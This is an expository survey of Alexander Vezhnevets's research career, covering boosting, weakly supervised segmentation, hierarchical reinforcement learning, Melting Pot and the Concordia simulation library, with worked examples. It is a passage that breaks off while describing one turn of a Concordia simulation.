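# Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets: a research career from computer vision to multi-agent AI

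## From Moscow to Edinburgh: learning from imperfect labels

Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists his papers from 2007 to 2026 on its page *Alexander Vezhnevets*, and they fall fairly cleanly into four phases.

Until 2015 Vezhnevets worked mostly on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows and where they are. Much of this work was on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image with a class such as "cow" or "grass".

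In 2016 he turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. His papers were about hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one level sets goals or plans and another carries them out through individual actions.

From 2019 he worked with his DeepMind colleague Joel Leibo on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn or act in one environment and affect each other's rewards. Since the end of 2023 his main subject has been generative agent-based modelling, which simulates interacting individuals whose behaviour comes from a generative model, usually a language model. Concordia, a software library for such simulations, dates from the same time.

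The papers up to 2015 repeatedly address a practical problem in supervised learning. A supervised learner needs labelled examples, but labels cost money to collect, are sometimes wrong, and often contain less detail than the desired output.

### Dates and affiliations

The 2005 conference paper *'Modest AdaBoost'* describes Alexander Vezhnevets as a fourth-year student at Moscow State University. His co-author, Vladimir Vezhnevets, was a research fellow at the university's Graphics and Media Lab. Alexander graduated with honours in 2006 and was a doctoral student at the same lab by June 2007, according to the author notes in the pair's *Learnable Swendsen-Wang Cuts for Image Segmentation*.

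His first paper with Joachim Buhmann of ETH Zurich came out in 2010, and his ETH doctoral thesis, *Weakly supervised semantic segmentation of natural images*, is from 2012. Neither dblp nor Vezhnevets's own *Publications* list names a supervisor, but it was probably Buhmann, because he co-authored all the papers from the Zurich years.

Vittorio Ferrari, the other regular co-author, was also at ETH in 2011 and had moved to the University of Edinburgh by 2012. Vezhnevets followed him there. The papers give no start or end date for the Edinburgh post, but Vezhnevets still gave ETH as his address in 2012 and gave Edinburgh in December 2013. He published his last Edinburgh papers in 2015 and his first DeepMind paper in June 2016.

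### Moscow: boosting and confusing samples

Boosting builds one accurate classifier out of many weak ones. A weak classifier can be as crude as a threshold on a single measurement (a "stump") and be right only somewhat more often than chance. The algorithm trains one weak classifier, raises the weight of the examples that classifier got wrong, trains the next on the reweighted data, and repeats this for perhaps a thousand rounds. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the weak ones.

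AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1996, is the standard version of boosting. It greedily minimises the sum of exp(−y·F(x)) over the training examples, where y is the true label (+1 or −1) and F(x) is the vote. The penalty for an example grows exponentially the further the vote is on the wrong side, so later rounds focus mostly on the examples that the vote keeps getting wrong.

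Modest AdaBoost was an attempt to curb overconfidence. In each round it also computes inverted weights, which are high for examples that earlier rounds already classify correctly. The better the new weak classifier does on those examples, the more the algorithm shrinks its vote. On standard datasets, Vezhnevets and Vezhnevets found test errors about 1 to 4 percent lower than with Gentle AdaBoost, a popular variant, though training error fell much more slowly. They had an intuition for why the method should help but said they had no proof.

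Two years later, in *Avoiding Boosting Overfitting by Removing Confusing Samples*, Vezhnevets and Barinova (2007) examined why boosting overfits badly on some datasets but hardly at all on others. An overfitted model fits accidents of the training data and does worse on new cases. They attributed the overfitting to overlapping classes.

Suppose a hundred patients have identical measurements, and seventy of them survive for five years while thirty do not. The best possible classifier predicts survival for all of them and is wrong about thirty. Those thirty are "confusing samples", meaning that their measurements make the opposite label more probable than the one they have. If the training set included all hundred patients, the seventy survivors would outweigh the other thirty, and the classifier would learn to predict survival. But real datasets seldom contain the same measurements twice,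 so a confusing sample usually has no matching examples to outweigh it, and boosting keeps raising its weight until the classifier fits it.

Vezhnevets and Barinova proved two simple facts about these samples. As the training set grows, their share tends to the error rate of the best possible classifier. And removing all of them leaves a problem without overlap that has the same ideal boundary as before. The catch is that spotting them takes the very probabilities that one is trying to learn, so the method estimates these roughly:

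1. Split the training data at random into three parts.
2. Train a boosted classifier on part one.
3. Calibrate it on part two, by fitting the numbers A and B in 1/(1 + exp(A·F(x) + B)). This formula turns the raw vote F(x) into a probability.
4. Use the calibrated classifier to estimate, for each example in part three, how probable its label is.
5. Repeat with fresh random splits, and average the estimates for each example.
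6. Discard every example whose own label comes out less probable than the opposite one, and train the final classifier on the rest.

Each estimate comes from a classifier that was not trained on the example in question. The share of examples discarded also serves as a forecast of the error on new data.

On artificial data made of two overlapping clouds of points, where the best possible error was about 16%, the results matched the theory. With 200 training points and 100 rounds, ordinary boosting had a test error of 19.72%, while boosting on the cleaned data had an error of 16.55%. About 10 to 15% of the discarded points did not need to be removed, but losing them did little harm. With 1,000 points and only 10 rounds, cleaning increased the error very slightly, because ordinary boosting had not yet begun to overfit.

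The main test used nine public datasets. Five of them show the range of results (all figures are percentages):

| Dataset | All data, 100 rounds | Cleaned, 100 rounds | All data, 1,000 rounds | Cleaned, 1,000 rounds | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 29.67 | 26.33 | 34.50 | 26.37 | 25.96 |
| Heart | 21.41 | 18.36 | 23.13 | 18.07 | 18.34 |
| German | 25.72 | 25.35 | 28.40 | 25.05 | 24.66 |
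| Breast | 4.60 | 3.65 | 4.77 | 3.67 | 3.73 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 8.47 | 13.59 | 2.04 | 2.12 | 6.49 |

The clearest success is on Haberman, a set of records on survival after breast cancer surgery. Going from 100 to 1,000 rounds raised the error of ordinary boosting by nearly five percentage points. On the cleaned data, the extra rounds barely changed the error, which stayed close to the forecast. MadaBoost, an earlier variant that caps the weights of hard examples, did not solve the problem on this dataset, and its error was 34.97% after 1,000 rounds.

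Cleaning increased the error on only one of the nine datasets, Tic-Tac-Toe, where Vezhnevets and Barinova had expected it to. The examples are finished boards, and the rules of the game determine each label, so the classes do not overlap and there are no confusing samples. Any example the method removes is a good one that was hard for the first-pass classifier. At 100 rounds of boosting, the error is much higher with cleaning than without it. By 1,000 rounds, boosting has learned the rule with or without cleaning, and the two errors are about equal.

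This is a limitation because someone with a new dataset may not know whether its classes overlap, but the paper contains a possible warning sign. The authors cleaned two halves of each dataset separately, trained a classifier on one half, and checked what share of its mistakes on the other half were examples that the cleaning had flagged. The share was between 68% and 89% on eight datasets, but 36% on Tic-Tac-Toe.

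Another Moscow paper from 2007, *Learnable Swendsen-Wang Cuts*, points towards his later work. Vezhnevets and Vezhnevets divided street photographs into superpixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels that an algorithm can treat as single units. Boosted decision trees then learned how likely two patches were to belong to the same region, and a random search looked for the most probable grouping. The method depended on people outlining the regions by hand, and the whole collection contained about a hundred images.

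### Zurich: pixel labels from image tags

Outlining regions by hand is slow, which keeps training sets small. Listing tags such as "cow, grass" is much quicker. Training on labels less detailed than the desired output is called weak supervision. In segmentation, this means a system has to work out which parts of the training images show a cow before it can learn what a cow looks like.

*Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation with a Multi-Image Model* (Vezhnevets, Ferrari and Buhmann, 2011) treated the whole training set as one network, in which every superpixel in every image is a node with an unknown label. Some links join neighbouring superpixels within an image. The paper introduced a second set of links, between superpixels that look alike in different images that share at least one tag. To keep the network manageable, the method links each superpixel to at most its 21 closest matches,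 with no more than three from any one image. Matches must also lie at roughly the same position in the frame, which helps to separate classes such as sky and water.

A labelling of all the superpixels has a total cost, or "energy", and the aim is to find a cheap one. The cost has these parts:

- **Appearance.** Each superpixel costs −log p, where p is the probability that a classifier gives to its label on the basis of colour and texture.
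- **Tags.** A label that is not among the image's tags costs infinity, which rules it out.
- **Links.** Two linked superpixels cost nothing if their labels agree and 1 − D if they differ, where D runs from 0 for identical-looking patches to 1 for very different ones. (The paper also calls D a similarity, but the formula only makes sense if D is a distance.)

In an example with invented numbers, one photograph is tagged "cow" and "grass" and another "dog" and "grass". Each contains a green patch and a brown one, and each patch can take either of its photograph's tags. The green patches look nearly the same (D = 0.1), so giving them different labels adds a penalty of 0.9. The link between them therefore favours "grass", the only label both photographs allow.

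The brown patches are less alike, with D = 0.6. Labelling both of them "grass" would avoid a link penalty of 0.4. But once the appearance classifier has learned grass from the green patches, it may give a brown patch a 5% chance of being grass, against 60% for "cow" in the first image and 60% for "dog" in the second. Two "grass" labels then have a total penalty of 2 × −ln 0.05, or about 6.0. "Cow" and "dog" have a total penalty of 2 × −ln 0.6 + 0.4, or about 1.4. The correct labelling therefore has the lower total penalty, even though nobody marked where the cow was.

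The algorithm alternates between refitting the appearance classifier with the labels held fixed and looking for a labelling that fits the model better with the classifier held fixed. A test image has no tags, so the method finds the five most similar training images, uses their tags to estimate which classes are likely, and links the test image's superpixels to theirs.

Background classes such as grass and sky take up most of the area in most photographs, and under weak supervision their labels tend to spread onto the objects. The authors therefore also added an "objectness" score, which uses cues such as a closed outline to estimate whether a patch belongs to an object of any class.

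On MSRC-21, a benchmark of 591 images with 21 classes, the model reached 67% accuracy on test images, both over all pixels and averaged over classes. The best earlier weakly supervised method averaged 50% over classes, and the 2010 method of Vezhnevets and Buhmann averaged 37%. Three systems trained on full pixel labels had scored 58%, 67% and 75%. A model trained only on image tags could therefore match a good fully supervised system from 2008, though not the best one from 2011.

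The links across images account for only part of the improvement. The class average was 53% without links or objectness, 55% with links alone, 59% with objectness alone, and 67% with both. The links seem to spread whatever the labelling already contains, so they help much more once objectness stops the model from labelling cows as grass.

The model labelled 97% of face pixels correctly but only 9% of body pixels. The "face" and "body" tags usually occur together, so they carry almost no information about which patch is which. With full pixel labels, accuracy on bodies rose to 49%.

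The next problem was how to weight and combine several kinds of visual evidence, such as colour, texture and local shape, which each give a different measure of similarity. With pixel labels, one could choose the weights that give the fewest errors, but tags alone don't show which pixels are labelled wrongly. In *Weakly Supervised Structured Output Learning for Semantic Segmentation*, Vezhnevets, Ferrari and Buhmann (2012) therefore measured consistency instead of accuracy. They split the training images into two halves and recovered pixel labels for one half with the help of its tags. Then they trained on the other half and predicted the labels of the first half with its tags hidden. They judged the weights by how closely the two sets of labels for the first half agreed.

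Each such check requires retraining the model, and the agreement score has many local peaks and no usable gradient. The authors therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose the next setting, favouring settings that look promising or whose scores are uncertain. It needed 66 evaluations to match the best result of a grid search that took 41,136.

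A model can be consistent and wrong, but the consistency test did not pick such a model on SIFT-flow, a harder benchmark with 33 classes. The weights it picked gave a class average of 21%, the same as weights picked using the true pixel labels. Equal weights gave 6%. The 2011 model had scored 14%, and fully supervised systems had scored between 13% and 29%. All of these scores are low, which reflects the state of the field in 2012.

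In a companion paper, *Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation with Expected Change* (2012), Vezhnevets, Buhmann and Ferrari asked how much a few pixel labels would add to the tags. Their system selects the superpixels whose true labels would, on average, change the most other labels in the training set, and a person labels those. With fewer than 17% of the superpixels labelled, it reached 97% of the accuracy of the same model with full labels, which suggests that most of the labels in a fully annotated training set were redundant.

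### Edinburgh: boxes for ImageNet

At Edinburgh the missing labels were bounding boxes, the rectangles that show where an object is. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images, had them for only about 10%. Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2013), in *Associative embeddings for large-scale knowledge transfer with self-assessment*, filled in missing boxes using those from related classes, so that boxes around kangaroos could help to locate koalas. Their method takes 1,000 candidate windows per image and describes each by its resemblance to known objects. It compresses that description to as few as three numbers per type of image feature, then predicts how far the window overlaps the object. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so a user can keep only the boxes that are probably good. In a test on 219 classes and half a million images, it produced boxes for 51% of the images, with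 an average overlap of 71% with the true box. This method scored each window separately, but Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015), in *Object localization in ImageNet by looking out of the window*, scored all the windows of an image together. A baseball is small and easy to miss, but many larger windows contain it, and if the appearance of each suggests that there is a small object inside, together they help to locate it. At an average overlap of 75%, the joint method could return boxes for 35% of images, against 28% for the earlier one.

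### What convolutional networks changed

The Zurich and Edinburgh segmentation methods are now outdated because they use features designed by hand, mostly histograms of colour, texture and local edge patterns. Convolutional networks instead learn their features from the images, as layers of small filters. They became the standard approach in computer vision after about 2012 and spread to weakly supervised segmentation a few years later.

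The usual method starts with a network trained only to name what an image contains. Its last convolutional layer still produces a coarse grid of local responses. Weighting these by how much each contributes to the score for "cow" gives a class activation map, which is a heat map of where the evidence for a cow lies. A second network then trains on a cleaned-up version of this map as if it were a pixel labelling made by hand. The large graph of links between training images is no longer necessary, because all the images train one shared set of network weights.

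Tags still provide little information. *Optimizing CAM Refinement with Swin-based Feature Affinity for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, a thesis from the Islamic University of Technology in Bangladesh, identifies sparse coverage and poor boundaries as the weaknesses of these heat maps. A network can recognise a cow from its head alone, so the heat map often highlights the head and misses most of the body.

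## Hierarchical reinforcement learning at DeepMind

Vezhnevets's first DeepMind paper, from June 2016, used hundreds of training runs, so he had probably moved there from Edinburgh in 2015 or early 2016.

An agent that chooses one action at a time struggles when reward comes only after a long sequence of actions, and Vezhnevets took up this problem. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to get past deadly traps and pick up a key before scoring any points.

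Suppose an agent must make 30 correct choices in a row to get its first reward, with four actions available each time. Random play would succeed about once in 4^30 attempts (roughly a billion billion). An agent with four ready-made routines of ten actions each might need only three correct choices, which random play would get right once in 64 attempts. But the routines have to come from somewhere, and most earlier systems relied on subgoals that programmers had written by hand.

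Even when a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. Agents also usually discount delayed rewards, for instance by multiplying them by 0.99 for every step of delay. At that rate, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

### Strategic Attentive Writer

In *Strategic Attentive Writer for Learning Macro-Actions*, Vezhnevets, Mnih and colleagues (2016) built an agent that uses a game's score to learn its own macro-actions, which are sequences of actions it settles on in advance. A macro-action is a simple kind of option, the field's term for behaviour that a higher level can select as a single choice.

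The agent keeps two plans. The action plan is a table with a row for each available action and a column for each of the next 500 steps, and higher entries make an action more probable at that step. The commitment plan is a single row with the probability of replanning at each coming step. Play then goes as follows:

1. The agent makes a random draw, using the commitment plan's probability for the current step, to decide whether to replan.
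2. If it does not replan, it moves both plans forward by one column and ignores the new screen.
3. If it does replan, a convolutional network processes the screen. The agent selects a stretch of the action plan, at a coarse or fine resolution, and adds an update to it.
4. It also rewrites the commitment plan from scratch. The new one marks a future step at which replanning is practically certain, and includes a learned chance of replanning sooner.
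5. In either case, the agent draws its next action from the first column of the action plan.

During training, a penalty for replanning encourages the agent to keep to each plan for longer. One version of the agent also adds random noise to the information that reaches the planner. Because a plan lasts for several steps, the noise makes the agent try out whole sequences of actions instead of single random actions.

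On Frostbite, a game about jumping between ice floes, this noisy version scored 8,108. The baseline, an LSTM (a standard network with memory) that chose one action at a time, scored 1,281. Both figures average the five best of 200 training runs with different settings, so they reflect what each method can achieve rather than its typical result.

One version or the other had the top score on six of the eight games tested. The LSTM won clearly on Breakout, where fast reactions matter more than planning and an agent that ignores the screen while following a plan is at a disadvantage. The agent can learn to make shorter plans when it needs to, as it did in the maze game Amidar whenever a roaming enemy came near.

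### FeUdal Networks

The agent's plans listed actions but did not represent their purpose. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) added an upper level that sets explicit goals. The idea came from feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1993. In their scheme, a manager tells a worker what to achieve, and the worker has to find out how.

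Explicit goals were also meant to avoid a known problem in systems that learned options from the score alone, where one option tended to handle the whole task or the upper level tended to switch options at every step.

**The Manager**, the upper level, converts the screen at step t into a list of numbers, s(t). This list is a point in a learned state space, where training determines what the numbers stand for. The Manager then outputs a goal, g(t), which is an arrow of length 1 in the same space.

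The goal is therefore a direction to move in. A lower level can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and the same direction can be useful in many situations. In the submarine game Seaquest, one learned goal made the submarine surface for air.

**The Worker**, the lower level, chooses the actions. It adds up the Manager's most recent goals and compresses the sum to 16 numbers. Its network produces another 16 numbers for each available action, and the actions that best match the compressed goal get the highest probabilities. The compression step has no constant term, so the Worker can't learn to replace the Manager's goals with a fixed signal.

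The Manager works on a slower time scale than the Worker. It sets a goal at every step, but each goal is evaluated by where the agent is c = 10 steps later. The Manager's memory has ten groups of cells that update in rotation, so each group changes only every tenth step and can hold information for longer. Ten steps is less than a second of play, since each action lasts four frames, but the discount factor gives the Manager a much longer horizon. On Montezuma's Revenge it was 0.999 for the Manager and 0.99 for the Worker, so a reward 500 steps away kept about 61% of its value for the Manager.

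#### How the two levels learn

Both levels learn from the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b, it equals a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

If the goal is (1, 0) and the state changes by (3, 4), the dot product is 1×3 + 0×4 = 3 and the vectors' lengths are 1 and 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A change of (30, 40) would also give 0.6, because the cosine depends only on direction.

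The Worker's intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself in addition to the game's score, averages this cosine over the last c goals:

r(t) = (1/c) × Σ cos( s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i) ), summed over i = 1 to c

In FeUdal Networks, the Worker's intrinsic reward compares the direction set by each recent goal with the direction the state has moved since. Dayan and Hinton wanted to hide the outside reward from the lower levels completely, but the Worker maximises the game's reward plus α times the intrinsic reward, where α is a setting between 0 and 1.

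The Manager learns only from the game's reward. Its update is:

∇g(t) = A(t) × ∇cos( s(t+c) − s(t), g(t) )

A(t) is the advantage, the return the agent went on to get minus the return the Manager had predicted. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state actually moved if the return was higher than predicted, and away from it if the return was lower.

In the example above, let the advantage be 2. At the goal (1, 0), the gradient of the cosine is (0, 0.8), so the update is (0, 1.6). A step of one tenth of that changes the goal to (1, 0.16), or about (0.99, 0.16) after rescaling to length 1. Its cosine with the actual movement rises from 0.6 to about 0.72. (In practice, the update changes the network's weights and not the goal itself.)

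No learning signal passes from the Worker back to the Manager. If it did, the goals would become internal signals with no particular meaning. The Manager's update also treats the states as fixed, because otherwise the network could raise the cosine similarity just by changing how it represents them.

The update can be derived from the standard policy gradient, which follows the gradient of an outcome's log-probability to make the outcome more likely if it was better than expected. If the probability that the Worker moves the state in some direction is proportional to exp(cosine between that direction and the goal), the log-probability is the cosine plus a constant, and its gradient is the one in the formula. A Worker that hasn't yet learned to follow goals won't behave this way, but its intrinsic reward encourages it to.

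#### Results

On Montezuma's Revenge, the LSTM baseline needed more than 300 million training steps to reach 400 points, the score for solving the first room. It then made no progress until about 900 million steps. FeUdal Networks solved the first room in under 200 million steps and then visited several more, scoring up to 2,600 points. Two of the learned subgoals, at a ladder and at the key, were roughly where other researchers had earlier placed theirs by hand.

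The results on other Atari games were mixed. The best FeUdal agent beat the others on Frostbite by a factor of seven, but the LSTM did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

The memory tasks took place in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment. One was a version of the water maze used with laboratory animals, in which the agent must find a hidden platform, then find it again from new starting points. Others required the agent to remember which of two objects carried a reward, or to pick the object it had not just seen. FeUdal Networks learned faster than the LSTM and finished with higher rewards. In the water maze, the FeUdal agent searched widely at first, then circled at the platform's distance from the centre until it hit the platform. The LSTM agent always circled at about the same distance, apparently without using its memory.

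Vezhnevets and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the design to see which ones mattered:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Train the goals through the Worker, with no intrinsic reward | Much worse |
| Train the goals with an ordinary policy gradient | Much worse |
| Use goals that are places instead of directions | Much worse |
| Give the Worker only the intrinsic reward | Worse, but better than the three changes above |
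| Give the Manager an ordinary LSTM | Learning fails |
| Judge goals after 1 step instead of 10 | Worse, but less so than the other changes |
| Use the Manager's slow memory alone, without the two levels | Generally worse than the ordinary LSTM |

The most surprising of these results is that cutting the horizon from ten steps to one had only a mild effect. Hierarchy is usually justified on the grounds that the upper level works over longer periods.

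### Hierarchy or exploration?

Two years later, in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out where the benefit comes from. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while non-hierarchical ones made almost no progress.

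In one experiment, an ordinary agent trained alongside a hierarchical one and got 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. It also learned from rewards summed over several steps. With these two changes, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on every task except one maze, where it was slightly worse. So the ordinary agent could learn the behaviour once the hierarchical agent had found it.

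Nachum and colleagues then replaced the hierarchy with simple exploration tricks. One trained five ordinary agents and handed control to a randomly chosen one every few steps. Another alternated between an agent that pursued reward and one that pursued random goals. Each trick matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit on these tasks came from better exploration.

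It is unclear how far this applies to FeUdal Networks, because Nachum and colleagues tested other hierarchical designs and warned that results might differ with other designs or tasks. Their robots could also observe everything relevant, whereas the DeepMind Lab tasks depended on memory. But exploration may well explain part of the score on Montezuma's Revenge. The Manager sometimes issued random goals to encourage exploration, and the 2017 tests did not isolate their effect. dblp lists no reply by Vezhnevets.

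Later results on Montezuma's Revenge also suggest that exploration matters more. In 2017, Vezhnevets and his co-authors already credited a method that rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations with a big advance on the game. In 2018 OpenAI's Random Network Distillation, which also rewards novelty and has no Manager or Worker, averaged about 8,000 points. Go-Explore, from Uber AI Labs, has no Manager or Worker either. It averaged more than 43,000 the following year by storing promising situations and returning to them before exploring further.

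FeUdal Networks are still a standard point of comparison. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, presents them as the extension of feudal methods to deep learning. *HERAKLES* (2025) reimplemented FeUdal Networks, with the same ten-step horizon, as a baseline for language-model agents.

### StarCraft II

Vezhnevets also worked on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and scout for an opponent they mostly can't see. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper he wrote with 24 co-authors, introduced a software environment for training agents on the game.

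The project led to AlphaStar, which DeepMind described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. It then trained in a league of agents, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. The final version ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's European server. The contributions statement lists Vezhnevets among the 32 people who "designed and built AlphaStar", but not among the 20 equal contributors.

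During training, AlphaStar's value function, which predicts the outcome of a game, received the opponent's observations as input. The value function was not needed in actual matches, so the agent gained no unfair view of the game. Vezhnevets's next hierarchical agent used hidden information in a similar way, but for a different purpose.

### Options as Responses

*OPtions as REsponses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) applied hierarchical reinforcement learning to games with several players. The upper level of its agent, OPRE, estimates what the other players may be doing and picks a response, and the lower level carries it out. Yuhuai Wu was an equal first author and Joel Leibo was the last author. It is the first joint paper by Leibo and Vezhnevets that dblp lists. A conference version followed in 2020.

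The main test was Running With Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors on a grid. Two players walk around collecting rock, paper and scissors tiles, and each sees only a small area. When one tags the other, the game ends, and the rewards depend on what each has collected. A good player scouts to see which tiles are missing, infers what the opponent is collecting, and gathers the counter to it.

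A loss in this game can have two causes. If an agent plays rock well against paper, its rock play needs no correction, but its choice of rock does. An ordinary agent gets the same bad reward either way. OPRE separates the two by using what the opponent saw, which is available after the game in the way that a replay is available to an athlete:

1. During training, one part of the network looks at the opponent's observations and sorts the situation into 16 categories, giving each a probability q. It learns the categories that best help to predict the agent's reward.
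2. Each category has its own option, which is a way of playing that responds to that kind of situation.
3. A second part of the network sees only what the agent itself has seen. It learns to guess the category probabilities, and its guess p is trained to match q.
4. In play, the agent mixes its options according to p and never uses the hidden information.

For example, suppose q gives 90% to one category and 10% to another, and their options step towards a paper tile with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With full information, the agent would take that step with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If its own guess, p, is 50–50, it takes the step with probability 0.5. Training corrects the guess towards 90–10. When p is far from q, training also corrects the options less, so a bad guess does less harm to a good option.

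The main comparison tested agents against unfamiliar opponents, an approach that Vezhnevets and Leibo later expanded in Melting Pot. Agents trained only against copies of their own design, then faced opponents that specialised in rock, paper or scissors. OPRE generalised best. An ordinary LSTM agent scored barely above chance, as did a second baseline whose value function received the hidden information. OPRE's advantage therefore depended on using that information to organise the agent's choices, not just on having access to it. An agent with a mixture of options but ordinary training also fell well short of OPRE.

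OPRE won most of its encounters with the new opponents but earned only part of the possible reward. A player earns the largest rewards by collecting almost only items that counter the opponent's, which is risky against a strong opponent. Having trained against other OPRE agents, OPRE played cautiously and won by small margins.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also ran a tournament of about 20 million games between 120 trained agents and the specialist opponents. The top 16 agents all used OPRE, three of them a variant of it. When the researchers forced an agent to use one option for a whole game, it collected a particular resource under some options, and watched the opponent or went to tag it under others. The games suit this design unusually well, though, because rock-paper-scissors has a small set of strategies, each with a clear counter.

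## Work with Joel Leibo: from Melting Pot to Concordia

Joel Leibo is a DeepMind research scientist who studied computational neuroscience at MIT. He works on cooperation in mixed-motive situations, where individuals' interests partly agree and partly conflict. He wants to reverse-engineer human cooperation "in order to build its principles into societies of intelligent machines", he wrote in the abstract of *Multiagent Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 seminar at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

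In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explained why the group started with social behaviour. They argued that human perception, memory and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size, and that people are distinguished by social skills such as persuading, negotiating, keeping promises and enforcing norms.

Leibo first studied these skills in agents trained by reward. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues used multi-agent reinforcement learning to model social dilemmas that play out over many actions instead of one choice. Leibo's first paper with Vezhnevets, on Options as Responses, tested agents against unfamiliar opponents in a single game. Their next project extended that kind of test to many games.

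### Melting Pot

Agents that train together may cooperate well only because they have learned one another's habits, and fail as soon as an unfamiliar agent joins. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic, so they have to cope with both.

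Melting Pot is a set of tests for this ability, and Vezhnevets was one of its four equal first authors. Each test, or "scenario", combines a substrate, which is the game's physical world, including its map, objects and rules, with a background population of other players. Developers can train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but the agents never meet the background population before the test.

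The score is the average reward of the agents under test, leaving out the background players. Suppose three agents earn 10, 14 and 18 points, an average of 14. If an agent that acts at random earns 2 points, and an "exploiter" trained directly on that test earns 22, the scaled score is (14 − 2)/(22 − 2) = 0.6. (The exploiter is only a rough upper limit, since other agents sometimes beat it.)

Some scenarios put the tested agents in the majority, to see whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In others they are a minority and have to learn the majority's habits. A third kind fills every place with copies of one agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does.

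Writing hundreds of background players by hand would take too long, so the group trained them with reinforcement learning as well. In the game Clean Up, players earn reward by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One background player cleans only when others are cleaning. The background players used a network based on FeUdal Networks, with goals taken from events in the game instead of being set by the Manager.

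The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 had more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and let players in the same game have different roles.

In 2021 the group tested three learning methods, including OPRE, the agent from Options as Responses. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The group also tested "prosocial" versions, in which all players shared the reward. The failures were of several kinds:

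- **Cooking.** No agent learned to prepare meals with a partner. Even in training, none did better than random play.
- **Competition.** In Capture the Flag and an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors, agents scored far below the exploiters.
- **Trust.** In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is risky unless others do it too, two of the prosocial methods did about as well in training as their selfish versions. In the tests they scored much closer to random, because they had learned only to cooperate and other players took advantage of them.
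- **Division of labour.** In one chemistry game, OPRE did well in most tests but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work.

Selfish training did not work in every game either, since only prosocial agents did significantly better than random in Clean Up. An agent therefore needs to adjust how much it cooperates to suit the agents it is playing with, and none of the methods reliably produced agents that did this. V-MPO, a general-purpose algorithm, had the best average score, ahead of OPRE, even though OPRE was designed for games with several players.

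Melting Pot is still in use. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analysed entries to a contest based on it. On the scale it used, a score above 1 means an entry beat the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0.

### Why the group turned to language models

In December 2023, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced Concordia, their library for simulating people with language models, in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Vezhnevets was the first author and Leibo the last.

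They objected mainly to how the older tools handled payoffs. In game theory, the modeller has to specify in advance what every combination of choices is worth to each player, and reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward from outside. That works for modelling berry harvesting, but it works badly for studying how people come to value something, as in a fashion or a financial bubble, where a thing is worth having largely because others want it.

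Language was another reason, because people govern shared resources with rules and laws that they state in words and argue about. Researchers can use agents that talk to study whether a fishing village would invent rules against overfishing, and under what conditions those rules would work.

Concordia agents do not have to pick the action with the best expected result. Instead, they follow an idea from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as though they were answering three questions:

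1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. How would someone like me act here?

In 2023 the group reasoned that a language model trained on huge amounts of human writing should be able to give realistic answers if it also knows an agent's history. They contrasted such an agent with the rational actor of economics, writing that "there is no utility function under the hood". They later developed this idea into a theory of appropriateness.

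The paper also suggests that the language model can be seen as a library of ready-made options, and that the text describing an agent's circumstances selects among them. This links it to Vezhnevets's earlier work on FeUdal Networks, which had to learn such behaviour from the score of each game, whereas a language model has learned it from text.

### One turn of a simulation

An agent's long-term memory is a collection of sentences about the agent's life so far. To create the initial memories, the language model writes a backstory from details such as age and personality traits, then turns it into memories from different ages.

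The whole memory may be too long for the language model to process at every step, so the agent has components that each keep a short, current statement about one topic, such as its plans or its finances. A component can use the language model to summarise relevant memories, or it can be ordinary code. A hunger component, for example, could count calories.

The Game Master, named after the storyteller in games such as Dungeons & Dragons, runs everything outside the agents' control. It has its own memory and components, and it tracks "grounded variables", quantities such as money or votes that have to stay consistent.

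One of the examples released with Concordia has four friends snowed in at a pub, two of whom are arguing about a crashed car. With invented details, one turn might go like this:

1. **Observation.** The Game Master tells Bob that Alice has sat down opposite him and asked when he will pay for her car. This goes into Bob's memory.
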